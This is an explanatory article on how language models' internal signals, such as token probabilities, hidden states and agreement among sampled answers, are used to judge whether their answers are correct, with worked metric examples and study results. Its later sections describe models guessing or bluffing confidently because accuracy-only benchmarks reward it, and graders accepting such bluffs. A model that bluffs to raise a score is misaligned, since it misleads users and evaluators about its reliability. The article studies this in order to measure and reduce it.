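# How language models' internal signals are used to check their own outputs

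## What signals a model gives about its own answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. Users see only the answer, but people who want to judge whether it is correct can also use *internal signals*, which come from the model itself and require no reference answer or outside tool. These signals are the probabilities, the vectors from which the model computed them, the other answers it gives when it is asked the same question again, and its reply when asked whether its first answer was right.

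Most questions people ask a model have no answer key, but every answer comes with some internal signal that can help check it. How useful that signal is depends partly on where in the computation it arises, which is easiest to see by following one question through the model.

### From question to answer

Take the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model first cuts it into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The vector that the model holds for a token at a given layer is a *hidden state*. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately.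 Both add to the vector and leave the old contents in the sum:

hidden state after layer ℓ = hidden state after layer ℓ−1 + attention updates + feed-forward update

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) uses the phrase "Michael Jordan plays" to illustrate how attention heads move information between positions. One head carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Another carries what the model retrieves at "Jordan" to the last position, where the model can then predict "basketball".

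After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The result is the *next-token distribution*. T is the *temperature*, a setting the operator chooses. Suppose only three tokens were possible, "Austin", "Houston" and "Dallas", with logits 4, 2 and 1. At T = 1 their probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. At T = 2 they flatten to 63%, 23% and 14%. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. *Sampling* draws one at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

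The last step also works on the hidden states of earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. *MicroLens* (2026) applies it to the Dallas prompt and similar ones in Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. It also tests a refinement, the J-lens, which uses the model's derivatives to adjust each vector before reading it. With the J-lens, the state's name became readable before the capital's in 92% of the US prompts, at a median of layer 23 for the state and layer 27 for the capital. Replacing "Texas" with "California" inside the model at the "Dallas" token changed the answer to "Sacramento", so the model was using the intermediate step. For cities outside the US, this order mostly disappeared, as it would if the model had memorised the link from city to capital. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that the logit lens shows what information a layer contains, but later layers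 may overwrite that information or never use it.

An answer usually has several tokens. Its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the tokens before it. If "It", "is" and "Austin" have probabilities 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, then "It is Austin" has probability 0.072.

### Four places to read uncertainty

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing methods by where in this computation they measure uncertainty. It names four points, and the values at each can be computed from those at the point before. The table lists the four points with test results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The results are given as AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing.

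| Reading point | What the method reads | What this step discards | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component updates | What each attention head or feed-forward network adds | – | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |
| Hidden states | The running sum of the updates | Which component added what | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Token probabilities | The next-token distribution | The length of the vector | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
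| Meanings | How probability divides among distinct answers | The wording | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |

Information lost at one step of producing and grouping answers can't be recovered from the results of later steps. Different sets of updates can add up to the same hidden state. The model rescales that state before computing logits, so doubling the state leaves the token probabilities unchanged. Grouping answers by meaning then counts "10 cents" and "$0.10" as the same answer.

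Comparing only the meanings of sampled answers discards information, and whether that matters depends on the question. Liang and colleagues contrast two cases from a very small model. On a maths problem, the sampled answers all gave the same wrong result, so comparing their meanings showed no uncertainty, even though the hidden state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty. On an opinion question, every answer took the same stance, but the token probabilities were spread over many phrasings, which suggested uncertainty. Discarding the differences in wording helped in the second case because they were noise.

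The table suggests that the losses are modest on factual questions. The researchers took 3,000 questions from each of two trivia sets and one multiple-choice exam, and trained classifiers to predict whether the model's answer was correct. The classifier in each row also received everything from the rows below it, including statistics from 20 sampled answers. The ordering of the rows is therefore partly built in, and the figures measure what reading the model's internals adds to sampled answers, rather than how well it works alone. It added most where the model was confidently wrong. Many users can use only the method in the last row, because their interface returns only text.

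*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces variation in a model's output to four sources: the input, the parameters, the token distributions and the decoding procedure. Running the same prompt again on the same weights keeps the input and parameters fixed. An error stored firmly in the weights therefore comes back every time, so resampling can miss it. Methods based on agreement between samples still did best overall among the 21 that Ou and colleagues compared, although the ranking changed with the task and the generation settings.

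### Why a likely answer need not be a true one

The probability a model assigns to an answer is the probability of that exact string as a continuation of the prompt, which is different from the probability that the answer is right.

A string's probability can differ from the probability of the answer it gives, because the same answer can be worded in several ways. Suppose the Dallas question yields "Houston" with probability 0.35, "Austin" with 0.30, "It's Austin" with 0.20 and "The capital is Austin" with 0.10. The most likely string is wrong, but the three strings that answer Austin have a total probability of 0.60. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define confidence by this kind of sum. They sample 50 responses, group them by meaning and take the share of the largest group. Length also distorts comparisons, since every extra token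 multiplies a string's probability by a number no greater than one.

A model can also assign high probability to wrong answers. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once wrongly. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability. When the errors were random, the 86-million-parameter model gave it 59.0%. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the model gave the correct solution no advantage, with a share of 48.8%, or 49.3% among solutions of equal length. The correct solution did get the larger share against one false rule that was constructed differently, so consistency alone does not determine the result. These are toy models trained on an artificial corpus, but popular misconceptions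 are more like a consistent false rule than random errors.

The same experiment shows that comparing the probabilities of two candidate answers can be misleading. In 87.4% of comparisons, the correct solution had a higher probability than the single wrong one in the corpus. That is far more than a share of 59.0% would suggest, because the random errors could take a dozen forms on average, and each form had only a small part of the probability.

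Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, can weaken *calibration*, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Base models learn by minimising a loss that penalises misplaced probability. If a model gave its preferred answers 70% probability and they were right 60% of the time, lowering that probability would reduce the loss, so training tends to remove the mismatch. Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration in nearly all the base models they tested when the models answered directly. Training on human preferences or rewards does not push models towards calibration in this way. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the version tuned on preferred and rejected answers was markedly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version tuned only on example answers were better calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues,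 2025) reprints histograms from 2023 in which OpenAI's GPT-4 is well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so after it.

Having the model write a reasoning trace before its answer also disrupts calibration, sometimes in the opposite direction. On grade-school maths, the most frequent answer was almost always right but often made up less than half of the sampled answers, so the model appeared underconfident.

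### Internal signals and external checks

An *external check* is a test whose result does not depend on a model's judgement, such as running a program or passing a formal proof to a proof checker. A program can crash even when the model assigned its text a high probability. Internal signals come from the same weights as the answer, so one gap in training can make both wrong.

Several popular methods combine a model's judgement with outside help. A process reward model, often separate from the model being checked, scores each step of a reasoning trace. It is trained on labelled example steps, and the labels may come from people or from known final answers. The labels bring in outside information, but the score for a new step is still a model's judgement. In debate, copies of one model argue for opposing answers before a judge, which may be a person or another model. The copies share the same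 weights and much the same gaps in knowledge. Probes, small classifiers that predict correctness from hidden states, also need labelled answers for training. Even counting how often answers agree may require help, since a person or model has to decide which answers mean the same. Nakkiran and colleagues used a second language model to do this for answers outside mathematics.

An external check such as a test suite also has a weakness, since it covers only what its writer thought to include. If a model wrote the tests, the check again depends on that model's judgement of what counts as correct.

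### When checking is easier than answering

A model can help check its own work, circular as that looks, because judging a proposed answer is often easier than producing one. This difference is called the *generation–verification gap*. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates three versions of it. Some computational problems have solutions that are hard to find but quick to confirm. With facts, recognising a name is easier than recalling it. In matters of taste, where no objective measure exists, a reader can prefer prose that they could not write.

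Models find it easier to check facts than to produce them, partly because checking only requires choosing between "yes" and "no", while producing an answer requires getting a whole sequence of tokens right. Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models invented facts, such as that "Hoibalbali" cures a made-up disease. The models could check the facts before they could produce them, and checking also held up better when the models were later trained on unrelated material.

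A larger model showed the same gap on real data. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When asked whether a given score was correct, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the first result, because random guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right but hardly any basketball scores. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, asking the model about both claims would lead it to accept only the correct one 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise, it would accept both or neither. The 70% is 0.80 × 0.88, which assumes the two verdicts are independent.

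*Hard2Verify* (2025) had models check the steps of their own solutions to very hard math problems, and compared their judgments with those of human annotators. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right. A model that approved every step would judge correctly only the steps it had got right, so the higher share means that the models caught some of their own errors.

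Kalai and colleagues give the asymmetry a formal basis. Any base model can serve as a validity classifier: call a statement valid if the model gives it more than 1/|E| probability, where E is the set of plausible errors. Test this classifier on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. Then

error rate in generation ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where V is the set of valid statements and δ is a measure of miscalibration, usually small after the first stage of training. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and a classifier that errs on 20% of the mix implies a generator that errs on roughly 40% of its output or more. The bound runs in one direction only. It shows that generating well requires telling valid from invalid, and it does not promise that a model will judge well when someone asks it to.

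When the training data contain too little about a fact, a model learns neither to produce the right answer nor to check it. Facts that change cause a subtler failure. After Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a new answer, the models produced it but still confirmed the old one too. GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 showed traces of the same problem with music charts. They were more likely to accept a song that had held the same rank a week earlier or later than a random song from the top ten. More reasoning did not fix this, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false claims. Checking is also harder when the wrong answer is plausible. "London" is harder to reject as the capital of France than "banana", and a model that checks its own answers has to judge the errors it found most plausible.

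The usual comparison also assumes there is a standard to check against. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that writing the standard, such as a full list of acceptable answers, is itself generation. It also cites a contrary result from software testing, where models were better at writing rules for a program's correct output than at recognising which rules were correct.

### What people use the signals for

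In the simplest use, a system generates several answers to one question and keeps the one with the best score or the most votes. Only the ranking of the answers matters, so a signal that is uniformly too high doesn't affect the choice.

To decide when to abstain, a system must compare its confidence on different questions with a fixed threshold. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold t in the instructions: a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1−t) points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the probability of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.9 a mistake loses 9 points, so a model that is right 80% of the time would lose one point per answer on average. It would still answer if its confidence signal overstated that probability as more than 90%. A system can also ask the user to clarify, use more computation or pass the question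 to a person instead of abstaining.

The third use is training, where the signal serves as an intrinsic reward, meaning a reward computed only from the model's own confidence or the agreement among its samples. Training changes the weights to raise this signal, which can rise because the model becomes more accurate or because it becomes more uniformly confident in the same mistakes.

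## Testing whether a signal tracks correctness

Anyone who plans to rely on a signal should first test it on questions with known answers. For each answer the model gives, the tester records the signal's score and labels the answer right or wrong, then checks how well the scores match the labels.

### Setting up the test

The tester first has to define what counts as correct. Exact matching rejects correct answers worded differently from the answer key. Comparing meanings avoids that, but a person or another model has to grade the answers, and both make mistakes. Liang and colleagues found that papers often don't say which method they used, even though results from different methods aren't comparable. They also distinguish correctness from other properties a signal might track, such as whether a supplied document supports the answer or whether the question has a valid answer.

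Any method with adjustable parts, such as a probe or a threshold, needs labelled data separate from the data used for the final measurement. All sampled answers to a question should go on the same side of the split, because otherwise a probe can score well just by recognising the question.

A new signal also needs to beat simple baselines that take little compute. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that computes several of these from the token probabilities of a single answer, without generating any more text. They include the probability of the whole answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the lowest probability of any token. The length of the answer is another baseline, and it takes even less compute.

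### Four measures on six answers

Suppose a model answers six questions and gives a confidence for each answer. The four right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and the two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.4. Mean confidence is 0.65 and accuracy is 0.67, so the model's confidence is about right on average. It distinguishes right answers from wrong ones less well, because the wrong answer at 0.7 ranks above the right answers at 0.6 and 0.5.

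*AUROC* measures that second ability. The tester pairs every right answer with every wrong one and counts the pairs in which the right answer has the higher score:

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × ties) / all pairs

This example has 4 × 2 = 8 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The wrong answer at 0.7 ranks above the right ones at 0.6 and 0.5. In the other six pairs, the right answer has the higher confidence, so AUROC is 6/8 = 0.75. Halving every confidence would leave AUROC at 0.75 because only the order matters.

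*Expected calibration error* (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

With all six answers in one bin, ECE is 0.02. With the top three in one bin and the bottom three in another, it is 0.15, because both halves are 67% accurate while their mean confidences are 0.8 and 0.5. With one answer per bin it is 0.38, which means little because a single answer is either 0% or 100% accurate. ECE therefore needs many answers per bin, and two ECE figures are comparable only if they use the same bins.

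The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (confidenceᵢ − outcomeᵢ)²

The six answers have a Brier score of 0.185, where lower is better. Giving all six the same confidence of 0.67 would score 0.222, so the model's varying confidence helps. Poor calibration and poor ranking both raise the score, so it alone doesn't show which is at fault.

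In selective prediction, a system answers only when confidence passes a threshold. The most direct measure for this is the *risk–coverage curve*, which plots the error rate among answered questions (risk) against the share of questions answered (coverage).

| Answers given | Lowest confidence | Coverage | Wrong answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.9 | 17% | 0 | 0% |
| Top 2 | 0.8 | 33% | 0 | 0% |
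| Top 3 | 0.7 | 50% | 1 | 33% |
| Top 4 | 0.6 | 67% | 1 | 25% |
| Top 5 | 0.5 | 83% | 1 | 20% |
| All 6 | 0.4 | 100% | 2 | 33% |

Answering the top two gives no errors, but answering the top three gives the same error rate as answering all six. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of the last column, 0.186. The best possible ordering of these answers would give 0.089, and a random ordering would average 0.333. AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking, so it isn't a fair way to compare signals from models with different accuracy.

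The right measure depends on how the signal will be used. To pick the best of several answers, a signal only needs to rank them well. A rule such as "answer only if the score is above 0.9" also needs calibrated scores, meaning that answers scored 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking, or the reverse. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a model that assigns 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for separating right answers from wrong ones. Of 146 papers on predicting correctness that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 81 reported only ranking measures, which don't show whether the scores were calibrated.

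### Repairing calibration with temperature

When confidence is consistently too extreme or too cautious, *temperature scaling* can often repair it. The method borrows the temperature T from the softmax formula but applies it after the model has answered, so the answer stays the same. For a single confidence p:

log-odds L = ln(p / (1 − p))

rescaled confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−L / T))

A T above 1 pulls confidence towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes it towards 0 or 1. The tester chooses the T that best fits a set of labelled answers, usually by minimising the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

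Suppose the model had given the same six answers more extreme confidences of, in order, 0.99, 0.94, 0.84, 0.69, 0.50 and 0.31. The mean would be 0.71, above the accuracy of 0.67. Setting T = 2 restores the original six values, apart from rounding, and improves the Brier score from 0.192 to 0.185. AUROC stays at 0.75 because dividing all log-odds by the same positive number can't change which of two answers scores higher. Temperature scaling therefore doesn't make a single score better at spotting errors. It also leaves a confidence of 0.5 unchanged, even if the model is right 80% of the time when it reports 0.5.

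The same holds for the confidence in the chosen option when there are only two options. With three or more, the ranking of questions can change, because confidence in the top option also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the others. Suppose two questions have four options each. On the first, the top option has probability 0.70, one rival has 0.28 and the other two have 0.01 each. On the second, the top option has 0.76 and the other three have 0.08 each. At T = 2, confidence falls to 0.53 on the first question and 0.51 on the second, which reverses their order. The chosen option on each question stays the same, but AUROC across questions may change and needs to be measured again.

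### Good scores for the wrong reason

A signal can have a high AUROC because it detects hard questions rather than wrong answers. Suppose a system samples ten answers to an easy question, nine of them right, and ten to a hard question, one of them right. The signal gives every answer to the easy question a score of 0.9 and every answer to the hard one 0.2. Over all 20 answers, AUROC is 0.90, but within either question it is 0.5 because all ten scores are equal. The signal would help decide which questions to pass to a person, but not which of the ten answers to choose. To test whether a signal can choose among answers, the tester should compute AUROC within each problem and average it over the problems that have both right and wrong answers.

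If wrong answers tend to be longer, a probability score may separate them from right ones through length alone, because extra tokens lower an answer's probability. The tester can check for this by computing the AUROC of length by itself and by comparing only answers of similar length.

Wrong labels can distort the result in either direction. In the six-answer example, suppose the answer at 0.7 was right but exact matching rejected it because of its format. Correcting that one label raises AUROC from 0.75 to 1. Random mistakes pull AUROC towards 0.5. If half the answers are right and the grader mislabels 10% of them at random, even a perfect signal reaches only about 0.90. Other mistakes can make a signal look better than it is. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders may sometimes accept wrong bluffs. If confident bluffs pass more often, confidence will look too reliable.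 The toolkit from Bouchard and colleagues can combine several signals and tune their weights on labelled questions. If the user supplies no grader, the model that wrote the answers also grades them, so the labels are not independent of the model, though it does get the answer key.

### Four estimators compared

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) compared four signals on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The tasks were yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD 2.0), trivia (TriviaQA) and grade-school maths (GSM8K).

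The researchers tested four signals. Verbal confidence is a number the model states along with its answer. They also tried a version of it that weights the stated numbers by agreement among five answers. Sequence probability is the probability of the whole answer. Sample consistency is the average similarity of five sampled answers. CoCoA multiplies the answer's negative log-probability by its average dissimilarity to ten other samples. Each cell gives AUROC (higher is better), then ECE (lower is better).

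| Signal | BoolQ | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence, one answer | 0.646 / 0.183 | 0.573 / 0.124 | 0.700 / 0.309 | 0.548 / 0.335 |
| Verbal confidence, five answers | 0.636 / 0.168 | 0.746 / 0.113 | 0.690 / 0.233 | 0.736 / 0.145 |
| Sequence probability | 0.673 / 0.203 | 0.836 / 0.122 | 0.841 / 0.147 | 0.838 / 0.104 |
| Sample consistency | – | 0.758 / 0.149 | 0.793 / 0.134 | – |
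| CoCoA | 0.687 / 0.160 | 0.844 / 0.062 | 0.841 / 0.167 | 0.786 / 0.081 |

Verbal confidence from a single answer did worst on maths, where the model reported 98.8% on average and was right 65% of the time. Sequence probability, a baseline that needs little compute, ranked answers about as well as CoCoA, which uses ten extra samples. CoCoA's small lead on SQuAD is based on only about 34 wrong answers.

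CoCoA had the lower ECE on three of the four tasks, but this is weaker evidence than the ranking comparison. Neither CoCoA nor the raw sequence score is a confidence between 0 and 1, so Hobelsberger and colleagues rescaled both using the range of scores in the test set. The same answer could get a different confidence in a different batch. The answers also varied between methods, with accuracy on the maths task ranging from 65% to 78%. The researchers expect the broad pattern to hold for larger models, which they did not test.

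Their results also show why a threshold needs testing on the kind of question it will be used on. They kept only answers with a CoCoA confidence above 0.8. On SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension, this kept 72% of the answers, and 4% of those were wrong. On TriviaQA it kept 53%, and 13% of those were wrong. A team that chose the threshold using SQuAD would therefore have had about three times the error rate on TriviaQA.

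In the six-answer example, a threshold of 0.75 gives no errors, but only two answers pass it, which is too few to show that the error rate is low. A tester needs at least 59 accepted answers without an error to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. This holds only if the tester chose the threshold on other data.

### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

Many public benchmarks report only accuracy, which ignores confidence. Kalai and colleagues argue that this encourages models to guess when they are unsure. If a right answer earns one point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose models and training methods, so models continue to guess.

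Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. If each correct answer earned a point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4, both lower than the 0 for a model that never answered.

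In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested their remedy, a stated penalty for errors, on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a safeguard, each model answered twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. The safeguard lowered accuracy for all four models, with GPT-5 falling from 0.49 to 0.42. When scoring included a stated penalty of one point per error, the safeguard raised all four models' scores, with GPT-5 rising from 0.18 to 0.30.

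The penalty reversed the result even when the researchers didn't tell the models about it. The safeguard raised all four scores, including GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28. Telling the models about the penalty raised scores further, mostly for models without the safeguard. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely specify how sure they want a model to be.

Yona and colleagues put more of the blame on weak discrimination, meaning models can't separate their right answers from their wrong ones well enough. In the studies they reviewed, AUROC on realistic factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut errors to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the share withheld was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above. They would rather have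 models give uncertain answers with an honest hedge than withhold them.

These explanations are compatible because discrimination determines the risk–coverage curve, while incentives influence where on that curve a model operates. With stated penalties of three and nine points, all four models in the SimpleQA experiment scored below zero without the safeguard. Weak discrimination can't explain that, because a model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones could still score zero by always abstaining. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also supports treating abstention as a separate skill. It reports that a model with 4 billion parameters can match the calibration of frontier models, and that more accurate frontier models were not better calibrated.

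Internal signals may be better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. But Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which truthfulness probes generalised poorly, so good results may not carry over to new kinds of question.

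## Scoring an answer by its token probabilities

The scores that take the least compute use numbers the model already computed while writing its answer. They can use either the probability of each token the model wrote or the shape of the whole next-token distribution. In tests by Hobelsberger and colleagues, the probability of the whole answer did well at ranking short answers. Long reasoning traces are harder to score because thousands of probabilities have to be combined into one number, which can mainly reflect the trace's length.

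### Five formulas

Let p(yᵢ) be the probability of the token written at position i, given everything before it, and let n be the number of tokens. The log-probability of the whole answer is a sum, and dividing by n gives the length-averaged version:

sum = Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ)

average = (1/n) Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ)

Both are zero or negative, and values closer to zero mean a more probable answer. Perplexity, a common measure, is exp(−average), so it gives the same ranking of answers as the average.

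The sum penalises every extra token and so favours short answers. The average removes that penalty, which can change the winner:

| Answer | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Two tokens at 0.5 each | −1.39 | −0.69 |
| Four tokens at 0.7 each | −1.43 | −0.36 |
| Two tokens at 0.5, then six at 0.99 | −1.45 | −0.18 |

The first answer has a slightly higher sum than the second, but the second has a clearly higher average. The third answer is the first with six predictable tokens added. It's no more likely to be right, but it has the best average of the three because the added tokens reduce the effect of the two uncertain ones.

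The other three scores look at the alternatives the model did not choose. For one position, let pⱼ be the probability of token j and V the size of the vocabulary:

entropy = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

margin = highest probability − second-highest probability

self-certainty = −(1/V) Σⱼ ln(V × pⱼ)

Entropy, margin and self-certainty are each computed from the model's token probabilities at one position, and averaging over all positions gives a score for the whole answer. Low entropy means that a few tokens hold most of the probability. The margin depends only on the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. Self-certainty measures how far the distribution is from uniform. It gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so most of its value comes from tokens with very low probability.

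These scores can disagree as well. Take a vocabulary of four tokens and two possible distributions:

| Distribution | Highest probability | Margin | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| B: 0.60, 0.38, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 1.29 |

A is more certain by the highest probability and the margin, but B is more certain by entropy and self-certainty, because two tokens split nearly all of its probability. That split is harmless if the two tokens are synonyms, but it matters a great deal if they are different digits in a calculation. None of the formulas can distinguish these cases.

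### Choosing among sampled answers

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, compared such scores on maths problems. They sampled up to 64 responses per problem from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and kept the response with the best score. With self-certainty, results kept improving at 32 and 64 samples, while with the other scores they levelled off or declined after 16. Longer responses also tended to do better on these other scores, and perplexity favoured responses that never reached an answer, often because the model had started repeating itself. Repeated text is easy to predict, so it raises the average, as the filler in the first table does.

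Self-certainty alone still lost to majority voting, which keeps the most frequent answer. With 64 samples on MATH, a set of competition problems, it reached 56.7% against 63.4% for the vote. Kang and colleagues therefore combined the two. They ranked the N responses by self-certainty and gave the response at rank r a weighted vote:

votes = (N − r + 1)^p

At p = 0 every response has one vote. At p = 1.2 and N = 64 the top response has about 147 votes and the bottom one has one. This setting raised accuracy on MATH to 64.1%. Across four benchmarks, accuracy averaged 56.5% with the best p and 56.2% with plain voting. The best p changed with the number of samples, so getting even this small gain requires labelled questions to tune p.

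*Adapter Thickets* (2026) reports a gain of similar size from a simpler score, the average log-probability. With 160 votes per problem, keeping only each voter's highest-scoring responses added about half a point for three of the four response pools tested. It added nothing for the fourth, whose errors were the most correlated; filtering can't correct a vote when most of the high-scoring responses share the same mistake.

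Token-probability scores are more useful when voting for the most frequent answer isn't possible. Voting can fail for code because two correct programs rarely match word for word. On a code-generation benchmark, choosing the program with the highest self-certainty score beat greedy decoding for both models that Kang and colleagues tested.

### Deep Think with Confidence

A reasoning trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and one average over all of them can hide the stretch where the reasoning went wrong. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, look for that stretch. Their method, DeepConf, starts with a confidence value for each token, computed from the k most likely candidates at that position:

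token confidence = −(1/k) Σ ln p, summed over the top k candidates

This value is high when the model is certain. If one candidate has nearly all the probability, the other k − 1 have tiny probabilities, and their logarithms are large negative numbers, which the minus sign makes positive. If k equaled the vocabulary size, token confidence would equal self-certainty plus a constant.

DeepConf then averages token confidence over a sliding window, typically the last 2,048 tokens, and reduces the trace to one score. This score can be the lowest window average, the mean of the lowest 10% of window averages, or the average over the final 2,048 tokens, called tail confidence. For example, if a trace has six tokens with confidences 14, 15, 13, 6, 7 and 14, and the window is three tokens long, the window averages are 14, 11.3, 8.7 and 9. The lowest-window score is therefore 8.7, while the average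 over the whole trace is 11.5, which makes the dip at the fourth and fifth tokens much less visible.

After all traces for a problem are finished, DeepConf discards the low-scoring ones and weights each remaining vote by its trace's score. Suppose three traces answer 41 with scores of 9, 8 and 8, and two answer 42 with scores of 14 and 13. Plain voting picks 41 by three votes to two. Weighted voting picks 42 by 27 to 25, and keeping only the top two traces leaves only votes for 42.

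DeepConf can also stop weak traces before they finish. For each new problem, the model first writes 16 complete traces, and their lowest-window scores set a threshold. The top 10% of those traces pass in the aggressive version, and the top 90% in the cautious one. DeepConf then stops any later trace as soon as one window falls below the threshold. Filtering afterwards would discard the same traces, because a trace's lowest-window score can't rise as the trace continues. DeepConf also stops sampling new traces when one answer holds 95% of the weighted vote.

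Fu and colleagues tested five open models: DeepSeek-8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. The problems came from four maths competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, BRUMO 2025 and HMMT 2025) and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each problem they generated 4,096 traces, drew 512 for each vote and repeated the draw 64 times. The table shows percentage accuracy for some of the best and worst results, and the average over all 23 combinations of model and benchmark in the ablation.

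| Model and benchmark | Plain vote | Lowest window, top 10% | Tail, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 79.0 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 85.3 | 90.1 | 89.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 98.0 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 92.0 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6 | 77.9 | 75.7 |
| Average of 23 combinations | 83.0 | 84.4 | 84.5 |

The best-known result is the 99.9% on AIME 2025. Each competition has only 30 problems, so the gain from 97.0% is about one problem. The average gain is 1.5 points, and nearly all of it comes from discarding nine traces in ten. With the lowest-window score, weighting the votes without discarding any traces left the average at 83.0%, and discarding only the bottom tenth raised it to 83.1%. Aggressive filtering helps when the most confident traces are right but hurts when they agree on a wrong answer, as in the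 fourth and fifth rows.

The largest reduction in the main comparison was also on AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-120B, where the aggressive version generated 49 million tokens instead of 323 million (84.7% fewer) and accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%. Across three models and the four competitions, the aggressive version generated 44% to 85% fewer tokens, and the cautious version generated 19% to 59% fewer.

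Much of this saving comes from stopping once the votes agree, rather than from spotting bad traces. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, a full vote of 512 traces used 200 million tokens. Ending weak traces early reduced that to 140 million, and also stopping once the votes agreed reduced it to 66 million. With the cautious threshold, ending traces early saved only 6 million tokens, and the agreement rule saved another 106 million. A similar rule could work for a plain vote count, without token probabilities, but the main comparison was with a plain vote that always ran all 512 traces.

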